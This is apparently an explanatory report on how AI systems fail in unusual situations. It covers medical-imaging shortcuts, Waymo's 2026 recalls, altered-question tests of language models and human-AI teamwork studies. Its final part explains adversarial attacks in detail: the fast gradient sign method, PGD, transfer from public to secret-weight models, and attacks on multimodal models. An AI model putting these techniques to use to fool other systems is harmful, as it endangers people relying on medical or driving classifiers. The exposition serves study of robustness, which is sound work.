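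That detector was small by current standards. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Even with such varied training data, these models can still pick up differences between hospitals. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models for microscope images of tissue, which laboratories cut, stain and scan in slightly different ways. A simple classifier using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, correctly identified the type of cancer for 83% of the images and the hospital for 99.3%.

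De Jong and colleagues then traced the wrong diagnoses back to the training images that caused them. If hospitals made no difference, about a fifth of those images would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest matches came from that hospital.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres, and found the weakness to some degree in every model. In one example described by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, a model labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy samples. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness scores in Kömen and colleagues' study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher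 (a correlation of 0.692). This is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic about data than Geirhos and colleagues, because a collection that includes the same disease from many hospitals weakens the link between disease and hospital. But Kömen and colleagues point out that the usual training methods for these models capture any difference between images, including staining and scanning.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that finding hospital information in a model does not prove that its diagnoses depend on it. The review cites an experiment that filtered most of the hospital signal out of UNI, a pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnoses needed little of the hospital signal. The errors that de Jong and colleagues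 traced are stronger evidence that a model relies on the signal, because they connect it to particular wrong answers.

Testing a network at a new hospital will not reveal shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It can then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. For a classifier built on MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text, they measured 0.840 and 0.812. The gap was much smaller, but the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they inspected, three had a visible drain despite the label "no drain".

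Breaking the link between the cue and the answer remedies a shortcut. Zech and colleagues did this by balancing the data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead trains existing pathology models further, to make them less sensitive to differences in stain and scanner. Every model's score on the robustness index of Kömen and colleagues rose, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the models kept most of their ability to separate types of tissue. The scores tended to level off at around 0.9.

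### A missing fact

In his 1954 book comparing experts with formulas, Meehl imagined a sociologist predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An equation based on facts such as the professor's age, academic subject and introversion gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible sociologist would stick to the 90%. The equation does not include broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's several hundred past cases.

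Meehl called such situations broken-leg cases. The term now covers any prediction that is wrong because of a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. The broken leg is a situational detail, meaning a fact about one case that changes the right answer but is usually absent from similar cases.

More examples can't help, because a formula must give the same prediction for evenings with the same recorded facts, as it did for the patients with identical records. Among a million such evenings, 1,000 might involve a broken leg, and the formula would still predict 90% for each. Ten times as many evenings would only make the 90% slightly more precise. These errors are part of the floor, c, in the scaling law. A new input that records whether the person can walk would separate the 1,000 evenings from the rest.

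Besides the new input, the system needs some training examples with a "yes", or knowledge from elsewhere. If "broken leg" is "no" in every training example, coded as zero, its weight is always multiplied by zero and training never adjusts it. Meehl's sociologist already knew that a broken leg is one of many injuries that stop people getting about, and that going to the cinema requires getting about, so the sociologist needed no statistics on broken legs and cinemas. A language model can draw on a great deal of text about injuries, and a user can supply the missing fact in a sentence.

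Meehl did not intend the example as permission for experts to overrule formulas whenever they liked. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, whereas most of experts' reasons for making an exception are much weaker.

In medical imaging, the data a network receives can also lack the detail that decides a case. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that doctors diagnose pneumonia from a patient's history and symptoms as well as an X-ray, but their network received only the X-ray, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. They note that shrinking a high-resolution X-ray this far removes useful findings. A million more small copies would not restore a faint shadow erased by shrinking, but the full-size image would. People face the same limit when an image alone does not settle the diagnosis. In *Mask of Truth*, a study of which parts of medical images networks rely on, a radiologist commented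 that the diagnosis for one image would depend heavily on whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The most direct way to identify a cause is to change one thing and see whether the mistake goes away.

| Change to make | Likely cause if the mistake goes away | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a relevant fact that the system did not have | A missing fact | Add the input |
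| Alter the suspected cue and leave the real evidence alone | The wrong cue | Break the link between cue and answer in training |
| Retrain with more examples of the same kind, with the same inputs | Too few examples | Collect rare cases or show them more often |

Looking for a missing fact first makes sense because it needs no retraining. An engineer can give a specialist exactly what the system received, at the same resolution and without the patient's file, and ask for an answer. If the specialist can't answer, a fact is probably missing. The check is not conclusive, because networks sometimes detect patterns that specialists can't see. De Jong and colleagues mention genetic markers of cancer that some pathology models can detect from ordinary slides.

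To look for a shortcut, engineers need pairs of cases that differ only in the suspected cue. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single disease to an existing chest X-ray. The addition also changed the predictions for other diseases in every diagnostic model tested, including foundation models. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia. Another method covers part of the image. If a network still finds a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. But finding no shortcut this way doesn't rule one out. In *Mask of Truth*, performance on masked images revealed shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of one in detecting glaucoma, an eye disease. Maps of which image regions influence a network's output have a similar weakness, because the network may rely on the wrong feature within the right region.

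If the inputs contain the answer and changing the cues doesn't affect the result, the next step is to count the training examples of that kind and check whether errors rise as the counts fall. Retraining with more examples is the real test, but it needs careful design because the new examples may also stop the model from relying on a shortcut. If a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach, for example, adding a thousand beach cows to its training data might fix the failure without showing whether the cause was the rarity of the scene or a reliance on grass. Pasting the same cow onto a meadow distinguishes the two. If the classifier now recognizes the cow, the background was the problem. If it still fails, the breed may be rare in the training data, and more photographs of that breed are worth collecting.

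## How well do current systems handle unusual situations, compared with people?

The public record of how robotaxis handle rare situations is unusually detailed, because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to a regulator. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. But in 2026 it issued four recalls, each covering thousands of vehicles, because the cars mishandled floods, roadworks and police hand signals, all of which human drivers occasionally face and mostly cope with.

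### Closed lanes and hand signals

The first freeway incident was in Phoenix on 11 April, when a Waymo car failed to recognise a ramp-closure sign and drove past it into a planned construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update that required no dealer visits, because Waymo owns all the vehicles.

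This chronology comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too high a priority on avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. These faults need different repairs, because a car can fail to recognise a construction zone even with cones in front of its cameras, whereas one that steers through the cones to avoid something else may have detected them but given them too little weight.

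Waymo tried to fix both. It made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, raised the priority of those zones relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned construction better. That change resembles the extra input in the broken-leg case, because if Waymo knows beforehand that a ramp will be shut, the car no longer depends on reading the sign. Waymo began the update on 16 June and had installed it in every driverless car by 29 June. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

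By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the events that led the state to act. On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

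California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, starting 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard", citing their repeated incursions into places where people were working. Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department reached this view despite the corrective actions already in place. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, and at the end of the month it still had no other remedy for closed lanes.

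On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, one over closed lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The general fault was that a car could stop for a hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. A human driver who loses sight of an officer still knows that the officer is there. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

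Waymo had seen a similar fault with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that cars stopped or stopping for a bus with flashing red lights would set off again before the lights went out. New software was supposed to fix this, but most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, so in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it had worked.

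The flood recall also involved cars that had detected the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April, during extreme weather.

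The usual picture of a system that misses unusual details fits the Phoenix ramps well, but the other cases less well. With the buses, the officer and the flood, the car reacted to the unusual fact but then did the wrong thing. More examples of flooded roads would help a car recognise floods, but they would not determine how cautious it should be once it has recognised one. That depends on how its designers and its training balance delay against danger.

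### The crash record

Even so, the evidence is that the cars are much better drivers than people overall. The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

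| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million | Any that a person would typically report to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Single-vehicle | 85% fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | With injuries | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | about 271 million | With an airbag deployment | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | about 271 million | With serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

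The first row depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo reports minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so a plain count would be unfair to it. The study behind the IIHS figures, *Rise of the machines*, used the description of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Counting doubtful cases, 22% of the crashes qualified. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these happened in driverless operation. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same 50 million miles. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had missed more than two-thirds of its reportable crashes, which is hard to believe.

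Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) also reports IIHS's complaint that accurate comparisons are difficult because reporting rules vary across the country.

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance. They imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that average human drivers would have had. With numbers this small, we can learn little about rare disasters from that percentage. One more such crash, even one involving a road crew, would lower the reduction only to 93%.

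These comparisons also leave out most of the trouble in 2026. The closed-lane incidents of the autumn caused no crashes, so a crash count would miss all of them. Waymo opened freeway service to the public only in 2025, and an earlier edition of its comparison, with data through December 2025, used human benchmarks for surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a related reservation, because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. In the terms used at the start of this report, the crash record is close to an average-case test, while freeway roadworks are a shifted case.

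The eleven autumn incidents also can't be compared with a human rate. People certainly stray into closed lanes, but they don't file a report if they leave without hitting anything. Much of Waymo's advantage probably comes from the fact that people also drive drunk, tired and distracted. The crash record suggests that, on city streets, human lapses have so far caused more harm than gaps in the software.

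Because Waymo's cars share their software, a situation that defeats one car is likely to defeat others at the same place, whereas a person's misreading of some cones is limited to that driver. This is how seven cars came to enter the same kind of closure on one day in May, and three on 5 November. Shared software also lets Waymo change every car in about two weeks once it has found the right change, but the autumn incidents suggest that it had not found it in June.

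### Familiar questions with one detail changed

Clean experiments are easier with language models than on roads, because researchers can change one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes as it should. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made this kind of test well known in 2024 with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The best models' scores hardly changed.

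The team then added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 32 for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest. It fell by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early model that worked through a problem at length before answering.

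Learned patterns offer a natural explanation for the kiwi mistake, because in school problems a number that follows "but" usually matters and subtracting it is usually right. But Apple's team did not test people, and pupils have learned the same habit from the same sort of problem. Adults make similar mistakes. When the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked in 1981 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answered "two", although they knew that the story was about Noah.

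In the 2025 paper *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 medical examination questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that understood the case should still have been able to rule out the wrong options. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and by 9 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps. Part of the drop may come from the format, since rejecting every listed diagnosis is harder than spotting a familiar one, and doctors might score lower too.

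*Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, by Soffer and colleagues, tested models on an altered version of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says "I can't operate on him, he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, yet some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. This is a clearer case of a familiar pattern overriding a stated fact, because nothing in the text suggested a different answer.

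In all these tests the model had the decisive detail in front of it, as Waymo's cars had the school bus. The failures came from how the models used that detail, which makes them easier to fix than a missing fact. The results already suggested this, since models that reasoned before answering had the smallest losses on both the arithmetic and the examination questions.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are several generations old, so none of these figures, including their losses, describes the models of late 2026. We also can't tell from the improvement between 2024 and 2025 how much of the effect remains. The kiwi problem and the surgeon riddle have circulated so widely that a correct answer to either now proves very little. Measuring the remaining effect would require new questions, each in an original and an altered version, and a group of people to answer both versions.

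### Questions with no past cases

Forecasting is a broader test of whether AI can deal with the unfamiliar. A question such as whether a particular government will fall by August has no identical past cases to learn from, and its answer doesn't exist when the model is trained. A forecaster has to find out what is going on, pick a sensible base rate and decide how far the particulars should move it. If learned patterns were useless in unfamiliar situations, professional forecasters should easily outperform AI.

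Professional forecasters no longer have a clear lead over the best bots. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. In December, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points.

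Metaculus scores these contests by dividing the probability the professionals gave to the actual outcome by the probability the bots gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the professionals gave the outcome 50%, a 20-point lead for them means the bots gave it about 41%. A 0.26-point lead means the bots gave it 49.9%, so the gap practically closed within a year.

This is strong evidence against the general claim that AI fails whenever a situation is new, but weaker evidence about how well it handles decisive details. The score is an average, so it could hide bad misjudgements of a few odd questions. Pooling ten forecasts also reduces the effect of one forecaster's blunder, for both people and bots. When the decisive fact is in the news, a bot that searches for it can find it as easily as a person can, and a fact that only a few insiders know would help neither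 team.

### What people add when they know more

Doctors, judges and social workers often have facts that the software lacks. The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that the person will notice when such a fact makes the software's prediction wrong, and overrule it. This requires two separate abilities, having the decisive fact and weighing it correctly, and experiments suggest that people are much better at the first.

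Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested people and AI together in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases. The radiologists read the X-rays with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. The AI used only the X-rays.

Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved their judgement when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same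 image.

A made-up example shows why the second error matters. Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI also flags the X-ray, and its flags are six times as common in pneumonia too. If the two signals were independent, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the AI has mostly picked up the same shadow, its flag adds very little, and the right odds might be 7 to 9, or 44%. A fever recorded in the patient's file is separate evidence. If fever is four times as common in pneumonia and independent of the shadow, the odds become 28 to 9, or 76%. Nearly all of the rise from 40% then comes from the fever, whereas a doctor who counts the shadow twice would reach 80% without checking for fever.

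Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help. This casts doubt on the common safety arrangement of having a person work with an AI. However, the result depends on the particular AI and on how the experiment presented its predictions. The Swedish mammography trial got better results by using AI partly to decide how many radiologists should read each examination.

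The pattern holds well beyond radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain.

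The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered the result to 0.54 below the AI's own. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it can't. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, more combinations should now do worse than the AI alone.

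Studies of real overrides mostly support this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American bail decisions in which judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. There were signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. All the judges had access to facts outside the formula, but only a few used them to make better decisions, much as Meehl would have predicted.

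People can do better than the machine when its mistake is glaring. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline whose screening software showed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could see other information about the family and the call, which evidently didn't match the score. This is about as close as a field study gets to Meehl's broken leg, because the contradicting evidence was plainly available and people acted on it.

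People find it much harder to resist a wrong suggestion when the evidence is subtle. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

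How people and software work together may matter as much as what each knows. In the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, physicians did barely better with the model than without it, although the model alone did far better. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, tested a more structured arrangement in which a GPT-4 system and a physician each assessed a case, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians with conventional resources scored about 75%, and those who worked with the system scored between 82% and 85%. The system alone scored about 90%, so adding a physician still lowered the score a little. The trial used written cases that gave physicians and the system the same facts, so it couldn't measure the value of things a doctor in a clinic may notice that nobody has written down.

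## How can a tiny change to an image reverse an AI system's answer?

AI systems can fail by accident when they encounter floods, roadworks or unfamiliar hospitals, but someone can also make them fail deliberately with a change that nobody would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and used a program to search for the smallest change to each photograph that would make AlexNet label it "ostrich".

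The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. In 64 of the altered photographs, the average change to a colour value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals. In the best-known case, described in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, a network labelled a bright yellow school bus as an ostrich after the change.

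Researchers had assumed that a network would give two almost identical pictures the same label, and it usually does when the differences are random. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the network still identified about half of them correctly. When a program chose the changes, the network got every picture wrong, even though the changes were about a sixteenth as large.

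A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an opponent can find such a change without a long search. GoogLeNet, another image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, measured as the label's softmax share. The researchers changed the photograph's colour values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A safeguard that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed this error.

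### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation with a classifier that only calculates a weighted sum, like the one that scored a four-pixel picture as cat, dog or ship. That classifier's cat weights were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. An opponent can raise the cat score by brightening the three pixels with positive weights and darkening the one with a negative weight. If each pixel changes by one step, the score rises by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8, from −96.8 to −94.0. This is still far below the dog score of 437.9, because small changes to only four pixels add little to the sum.

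The same reasoning works for a picture of any size. Let x be the list of colour values and w the list of weights, so that the weighted sum is w·x. If the opponent may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is

δ = ε·sign(w),

where sign(w) is +1 for every positive weight and −1 for every negative one. The new score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Every colour value has now changed by as much as the budget allows, in whichever direction raises the score, so no other change within the budget can raise it further. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by the same amount.

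A typical input for an ImageNet classifier is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colours per pixel, which makes 150,528 colour values. Suppose that these values run from 0 to 1, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 1/255, a single colour step. The chosen change then moves the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Suppose also that there are only two categories, and that the score is how far "panda" leads "gibbon". A lead of 3 gives "panda" a softmax share of about 95%. Changing each colour value by at most one step subtracts 5.9 from the lead, which becomes −2.9, and the share falls to about 5%.

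### Why random noise does so little

Now suppose the opponent tosses a coin for each colour value to decide whether to raise or lower it. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel out. The sum of n random +1s and −1s typically has a size of about √n, which here is 388. The score therefore typically moves by

388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015,

and the panda's share changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

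In a picture with n inputs, the chosen change makes all n small pushes add up, while random noise mostly cancels itself out and leaves only about √n of them. The chosen change therefore has about √n times the effect of noise, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. In the table, only the size of the picture varies, while the invented weights and the limit of one colour step stay the same.

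| Colour values in the picture | Effect of chosen signs | Typical effect of random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00016 | 0.00008 | 2 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.12 | 0.002 | 55 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 5.9 | 0.015 | 388 |

A real classifier for larger pictures might have smaller weights, and then both effects would grow more slowly than they do here. Their ratio would stay the same, because smaller weights shrink both equally.

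Making the noise stronger doesn't help much either. To move the score by a typical 5.9, random noise would have to shift each colour value by about 388 steps, but the scale has only 255. Repeatedly trying new random signs at the original strength wouldn't help, because all 150,528 signs would have to be right to move the score by 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the chosen change on a real weighted-sum classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by as much as a quarter of the full range from black to white, which is a large amount, but people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

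### From weighted sums to networks

A deep network has many layers of weights, so an opponent can't simply read off the sign for each pixel. The gradient supplies it. For each colour value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the opponent leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. In symbols, the altered picture is

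x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss for the correct answer and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network, about as much work as training makes of a single picture.

The formula treats the network as if it were a weighted sum for small changes to the original picture. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but it can behave much like one over that range. Goodfellow and colleagues believed this near-linearity was the main cause of the weakness, though later researchers have disputed that. The formula produced effective attacks. With the same budget as in the test of 3s and 7s, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs,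 with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong labels.

The formula produces an untargeted error, meaning that any wrong answer will do. The panda became a gibbon because that was where the step happened to lead. In a targeted attack, the opponent picks the wrong answer in advance, as Szegedy and colleagues did with the ostrich. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the two formulas side by side. For a target t, the opponent uses the loss that the network would have if t were the correct answer, and steps downhill instead of uphill:

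x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

Targeted errors are usually harder to cause, because an ImageNet classifier can give 999 wrong answers and the attacker needs a specific one. They are also more useful, because the attacker may need a system to accept a particular forged picture and gain nothing from a random mistake.

### Taking many small steps

A single step is a crude attack because the gradient is only accurate close to the starting picture. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment in which the one-step method made an ImageNet classifier misclassify about 63–69% of pictures, for budgets between 2 and 32 colour steps. The sixteenfold increase in budget made very little difference. If the network behaved like a weighted sum over that distance, the effect on the score would also have grown sixteenfold. A long step probably takes the picture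 past the region where the original direction was the right one.

The remedy is to take a short step, recalculate the gradient at the new picture, and step again. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used as the main attack in their work on the worst-case test. Each round has two parts:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

The opponent first moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping, or "projection", then brings any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 4 and α is 1. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value rises to 121, 122, 123 and 124 and then stays there. If the gradient changes direction in the sixth round, the value goes back to 123, a correction that the single-step method cannot make.

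*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the one-step method was designed for speed rather than strength, and that repeated steps gave better results. PGD is still not guaranteed to find the worst change, because it only follows the slope from wherever it starts.

PGD also works on multimodal models. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, attacked several models with public weights, using ten steps and a budget of 4/255. They altered each photograph once, without tailoring the change to the questions they would ask. They then compared the models' answers about the altered photographs with their answers about the originals and about copies with random noise within the same budget.

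| Model and type of question | Original | Random noise | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, which objects are present | 85.7% | 85.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, how objects relate | 57.3% | 57.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4, which objects are present | 68.1% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4, how objects relate | 53.3% | 53.0% | 37.7% |

The comparison slightly favours the attack because most of the random changes were well below the limit. But the noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so doubling its strength would hardly have closed a gap of 15 or 20 points.

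The attacks harmed answers about how objects relate more than answers about which objects were present. After one attack, LLaVA-1.5 still answered correctly that a photograph showed no cherries or peaches, but no longer said that a biscuit was to the left of a banana. MedGemma, a version of Gemma for medicine, still identified a catheter on an altered chest X-ray but said that a cloudy patch in the left lung was in the right. A doctor who checked only which objects the model named would have missed that mistake.

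The damage varied greatly between tasks. On a large set of questions about chest X-rays, Gemma 4 fell from 76.4% to 17.4%, while MedGemma fell only from 85.9% to 74.1%.

### Fooling a model from the outside

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models keep secret. This secrecy gives limited protection because many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also fool models other than the one they were made for. An opponent can therefore do the calculation on a public model and use the resulting image to try to fool a secret one.

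Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in their first experiments. They altered digits to fool one network and tested them on another with half as many units in its hidden layers. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, although random noise of a larger average size caused it no errors. Digits altered to fool the second network caused only 6.6% errors in the first. The changes were the smallest that would fool the original network, so they were less likely to fool a different one. Some altered digits even transferred between networks trained on separate sets of digits.

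Goodfellow and colleagues found much stronger transfer with larger changes. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. Altered digits made to fool one of the twelve still caused the group to err 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for digits made to fool the whole group. Different kinds of network also tended to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple weighted-sum classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool another.

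The substitute model doesn't have to match the target closely. In the example with 150,528 colour values, suppose the opponent's substitute gives the right sign for only 55% of them. The 45% of changes that push the wrong way cancel most of the rest, leaving 10% of the full effect. That moves the score by 0.59, which is far less than 5.9 but still about 39 times the typical effect of random signs. Larger changes can make up the difference. At 16/255, the same substitute moves the score by about 9.4, more than is possible with perfect knowledge at 1/255.

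*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single pattern of small changes that fools a network when added to most natural photographs, and that also works on other networks. An attacker can therefore prepare the pattern before knowing which picture the system will receive.

### Current commercial models

Multimodal models of 2026 differ from AlexNet in almost every respect, including size, training and the kind of answer they give, so the weakness might have disappeared, or at least stopped transferring to models with secret weights. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1. They made the altered pictures using only public models, and used the commercial models only to check whether the pictures worked.

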